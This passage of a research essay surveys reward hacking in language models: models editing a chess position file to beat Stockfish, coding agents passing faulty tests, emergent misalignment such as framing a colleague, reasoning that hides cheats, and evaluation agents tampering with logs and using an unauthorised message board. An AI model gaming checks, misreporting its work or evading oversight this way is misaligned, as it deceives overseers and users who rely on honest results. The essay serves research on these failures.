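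*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests deliberately varying the quality of supervision so that the model learns how answers depend on the quality of the evaluator. In use, it is told to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Varying the supervision provides some information that a single standard of evaluation would not. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might learn to report the facts, or to simulate an evaluator a little better than the best one it has seen.

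## Language models with access to a chess position file or a test file

The agents in the mazes and in REALab learned only from their training in those environments. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including bug reports, stories about cheats, forged accounts, and complaints about programs that pass every test and then fail. It can therefore represent a chess position and the file that stores the position as two different things before it receives any reward.

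In the proposed Pong experiment, the agent first had to practise without reward until it could predict what each button does. A language model can learn much of the equivalent from reading. Reading doesn't determine whether the model will aim at the state or the record once developers start rewarding it for completing tasks. Language models also take instructions in words, which adds another possible objective, doing what the user asked. This may agree with the state, the record or neither.

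### A chess engine that none of the models could beat

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The models played Black through a command line. The prompt explained how to submit moves and suggested looking around first. The position was in a file that the models could edit. According to TIME, the models also had a scratchpad for their reasoning, which the researchers could read.

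Palisade tested seven models between 10 January and 13 February: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Only o1-preview and R1 tried to hack the game without a hint from the researchers, o1-preview 37% of the time and R1 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed hints before they tried, and o1 and o3-mini did not hack at all.

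The number of games is less certain. TIME reports hundreds per model, but another published count is 45 attempts in 122 games for o1-preview (37%) and 11 in 74 for R1 (15%). The R1 figure is 15% rather than 11% perhaps because it comes from a different draft or because someone confused the count with the percentage. The standard error with 74 games is about four percentage points, so the discrepancy matters little. The drafts also give different examples of models that often hack by default. The abstract that López quotes in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* names o1-preview and R1, while a later version replaces o1-preview with OpenAI's o3.

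The researchers left out preliminary tests in which o1-preview had hacked more often, because the rate later dropped. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thought OpenAI might have tightened the model's guardrails. He also thought the study probably underestimated R1's success rate, because heavy demand had made its servers unstable and left it less time for reasoning.

Some models hacked by changing the stored position to one in which they were clearly winning, so that the engine resigned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that others consulted Stockfish to choose their moves. Changing the stored position means the record no longer matches the game the two sides have played, whereas a model that consults the engine still makes legal moves and leaves the file correct. The 37% is therefore an upper limit on how often o1-preview tried to change the record.

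### An instruction to win

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "cheating". López quotes his argument that it is anthropomorphizing to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it solves the task with the moves available, which here included rewriting the position. On this view, a more plausible explanation is that nobody had properly instructed the models to make only legal moves. Editing the file despite that instruction would have been an alignment problem.

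An instruction to win permits more than an instruction to play. This distinction appears in o1-preview's scratchpad, which described the task as "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

A study of specification gaming arguably needs an ambiguous task. Users often give ambiguous instructions, such as telling a coding assistant to get the tests to pass, and it is useful to know how a model interprets them. The wording also can't explain the whole result, because five of the seven models didn't tamper with the game unless the researchers gave them hints. Still, a model that edits the file may be doing what it thinks the user wants, so the study can't show whether it would choose editing the file over playing the game if both were equally acceptable.

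The choice of opponent creates a further difficulty. Suppose a model gives weight *w* to the record and 1 − *w* to the game. Honest play wins with probability *p*, and a win satisfies both. Editing the file works with probability *q* and satisfies only the record. Editing is then the better choice when

*q* *w* > *p*, or *w* > *p* / *q*.

Against Stockfish, *p* is practically zero, so even a tiny weight on the record is enough to favor editing the file. Against an opponent the model beats half the time, with *q* = 0.9, *w* would have to be above 0.56. Researchers would learn much more about a model's preferences if it edited the file against the weaker opponent. They could also ask some copies of the model to win and others to play a legal game as well as they can.

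### Programs that pass and programs that work

The chess study can't connect the behaviour of o1-preview and R1 to their training, because outsiders don't know in detail which rewards shaped the models. Researchers can make that connection in coding experiments, where they choose the rewards. In these experiments, a working program corresponds to the game state, and a passed test corresponds to the record.

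| | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program works | Reward 1 | Reward 0; happens when the test itself is wrong |
| Program does not work | Reward 1; happens when the test misses a fault or the model tricks it | Reward 0 |

A program that doesn't solve its task can still pass a test by exiting before the checks run, or by detecting the test's inputs and returning the expected answers. Training on such tasks can therefore include episodes in which a faulty program is rewarded, because the reward is based on the test result.

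OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two copies of a model in the o3-mini family that trained on programming tasks. The copy with a weak grader learned to cheat, and the copy with a strong grader did not. Since both came from the same model family, the quality of the record probably explains most of the difference.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied an extreme case of the disagreement. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. Correct programs failed these tests, so honest work earned no reward and cheating earned the full reward. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly 100% of attempts.

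Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*.

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. If one of eight attempts cheats successfully and the others get no reward, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The cheating attempt gets *A* = 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If all eight cheat, or none does, the rewards are equal and the network stops changing. The model therefore has to find a cheat by chance before training can reinforce it, so researchers often describe the cheats to the model, either in the prompt or in documents given to it beforehand.

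### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that this happened to models that had learned to cheat in the company's coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with two sizes each of the openly available models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

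In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat and included a request not to use them. Following that request meant writing a working program, but the model was rewarded for passing the test. All four models learned to cheat in most of the training configurations.

In another version, the models first read about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In a third version, which the researchers ran by accident, the models read the documents and the prompt also mentioned the cheats, and all the models learned to cheat.

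The researchers then tested for misbehaviour in other settings. Misbehaviour rates were highest in a test called Frame Colleague, in which the model works for a trading firm and can falsely accuse a human colleague of a legal violation. The accusation would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. The table covers the trained models for which the researchers published transcripts.

| How the models learned about the cheats | Average misalignment over several tests | Frame Colleague |
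|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4.0% to 6.4% | 4% to 27% |
| Documents | 5.7% to 12.8% | 15% to 65% |
| Both | 2.3% to 14.8% | 0% to 71% |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating was consistent but broad misalignment was not. Frame Colleague accounted for most of the increase after training on documents. Some models had also changed before receiving any reward, and the smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misalignment even in a comparison run with the exploits disabled. The OpenAI study's results were also mixed. None of its models misbehaved on the main misalignment test, but the researchers report some subtler effects using three tests of deception.

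The UK researchers also found that a model's written reasoning could stop matching what it did. In runs with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the larger Olmo model more often cheated while writing as if it were solving the problem honestly. A developer who checks only the written record of how the model reached its answer would miss these cheats.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

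*Inoculation prompting* changes the instruction instead of the test. During training, the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour or permits it. In use, the model gets an ordinary prompt. The method concerns the relation between what the model was asked to do and what earned the reward:

| Instruction in training | Attempt | Follows the instruction | Passes the test | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
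| Write a working program | Honest, but fails the test | Yes | No | 0 |
| Write a working program | Cheats | No | Yes | 1 |
| Just pass the test | Honest, but fails the test | No | No | 0 |
| Just pass the test | Cheats | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Under the ordinary instruction, reward favours passing the test over doing what the user asked. Inoculation prompting changes the instruction so that the two agree in every attempt. Training then rewards following instructions and passing the test equally, and the developers hope that the model will learn to follow instructions. Such a model should write a working program when someone later asks for one.

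Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method without reinforcement learning. They trained models to imitate solutions that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer, then checked the models' own solutions on that test and two hidden ones. With an ordinary prompt, this training taught a small Qwen model to hard-code. When the training prompt asked for code that would work only on the visible test, the model learned much less of this habit. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though every training example was hard-coded. Prompts unrelated to cheating did much worse, so the benefit doesn't come just from changing the prompt between training and use.

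In another of their experiments, which used two closely connected features, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and all the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions about the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse. A designer can use the method only against a shortcut that somebody has already noticed.

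This might work because the changed prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour, so the weights need to change less. When a model learns to imitate a response that it currently gives with probability *π*, the push towards that response is proportional to 1 − *π*. If the model hard-codes an answer 1% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time when the prompt asks for it, 1 − *π* falls from 0.99 to 0.20. Wichers and colleagues found support for this explanation in four of their five cases, where prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Small differences in wording could still matter a lot. In a test of whether a model would agree with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with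 "Respond".

Jose and Stastny used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. They told the models in the prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat on the tests, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

The researchers then tried to achieve this without changing the training prompt. The model read about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheats. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had read none of the documents. On a combined score, where higher is worse, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary cheating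 runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. This is the most extreme of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, so *p* = 1/126, or about 0.008.

Documents could shape later training when they introduced a new association. One model was trained on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. After it then learned to cheat, it judged actions this way more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents on this scale can add an association but can't override the one between reward hacking and bad character that the model already learned from its original text. This explanation is tentative because they used one base model and one environment, but it suggests that a model's statements about cheating are a poor guide to how later rewards will change it.

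### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation prompting may also limit misbehaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for such answers. When they then asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. For the model trained on its own answers, the misalignment disappeared when the prompt was similar but harmless, and when it asked for right answers.

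In other experiments, harmless prompts brought the behaviour back. A model trained on insecure code, with a prompt that called the model malicious, later gave misaligned answers when a new prompt only asked it to seek the truth. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model.

Mixing in good examples had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on a mix of ordinary helpful conversation and up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time in standard tests. At the 90% share, the figure rose to 43.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as program code. A network can fit both kinds of training example by behaving differently in code and in conversation. Dubiński and colleagues still think the methods may be worth using, because they often remove misbehaviour in ordinary contexts and make it rarer in others.

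The UK researchers also tried inoculation prompting and found no clear benefit. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that invited the model to cheat, the opposite of Anthropic's result. In a discussion of Golechha and colleagues' work, a reader pointed out that most of the rates were low and the error bars wide, and the person who replied agreed that they supported few conclusions. The evidence that the method works in reinforcement learning therefore comes from Anthropic's experiment and Jose and Stastny's, and neither establishes how these models behave under every prompt that resembles their training.

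### Eleven hours or more than 270

Evaluators measuring a model's ability have to decide whether to count the record or the task. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

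In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses methods the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
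|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. If evaluators count the cheats as failures, its success rate is 30% and tasks of this length are beyond its time horizon. If they count the cheats as successes, the rate is 70% and the tasks are within the horizon. If they leave the cheats out, the rate is 50% and the tasks are exactly at the horizon.

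Counting a cheat as a success measures the ability to produce a passing result by any means. Counting it as a failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules, which may understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work without cheating. Leaving cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It inferred from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

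METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was open enough for people to detect. If future models seem to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected cheats is itself a record, and training or repeated adjustment can lower it without making models more honest.

### Agents that studied the scorer

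In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research staff, found that the agents seemed mainly concerned with how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the agents developed a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours. They then spent several days working on ways to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unauthorized message board.

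This resembles Cohen's agent, which experiments to find out what determines the number it receives. The agents already had a way to cheat when they turned to the scorer, so the obstacle was that the cheat might not be accepted in the record. The incident doesn't settle the dispute over whether trained systems pursue reward, because an agent may treat a good score as its assigned task, as o1-preview treated a win.

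Later reports suggest that models differ greatly in how often they take forbidden shortcuts, which the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, says that adding an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem effectively. In METR's 2025 measurements, however, such instructions did little to reduce reward hacking.

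The security company Gray Swan has published lower figures from 25 test scenarios. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (UA.News). In both benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 is among the models that cheat least and Grok and Gemini are among those that cheat most, but the rate for Opus 5.5 is more than twice as high in one benchmark as in the other. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

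### A tie broken in favour of the record

The original argument concerns data in which state and record always agree, but the coding experiments mostly describe a different problem. In an exploitable coding environment the two disagree, and the reward depends on passing the test, much as it depended on the register in REALab. A model that learns to cheat there has learned to do what was rewarded, and would have learned the same thing if the designers had openly defined the reward as "pass the test".

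The original argument applies better to the comparison runs, in which cheating earned no extra reward. Models trained with OpenAI's strong grader, or in a version of Jose and Stastny's environment without the weaknesses, didn't learn to cheat. If the tests in those runs were accurate, a model that aimed to write working programs and one that aimed to pass tests would have written the same honest code, so good behaviour there doesn't show which aim a model learned.

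Researchers could learn more by stopping a model's training in one of these runs and giving it coding problems with a test file it can edit. The problems should be easy enough for the model to solve honestly, since the chess models had little chance of beating Stockfish fairly. The instructions should say whether the model may edit the file.

They would also need to give the same problems to a copy from before the coding training. Both copies have read about programs that pass tests without working, so either may prefer one objective because of that text. If the trained copy edits the file more often than the earlier one, and the two are equally skilled at coding and at editing, the difference would have to come from the inductive bias of the network and its training method, because no rewards favoured a passed test over a working program.
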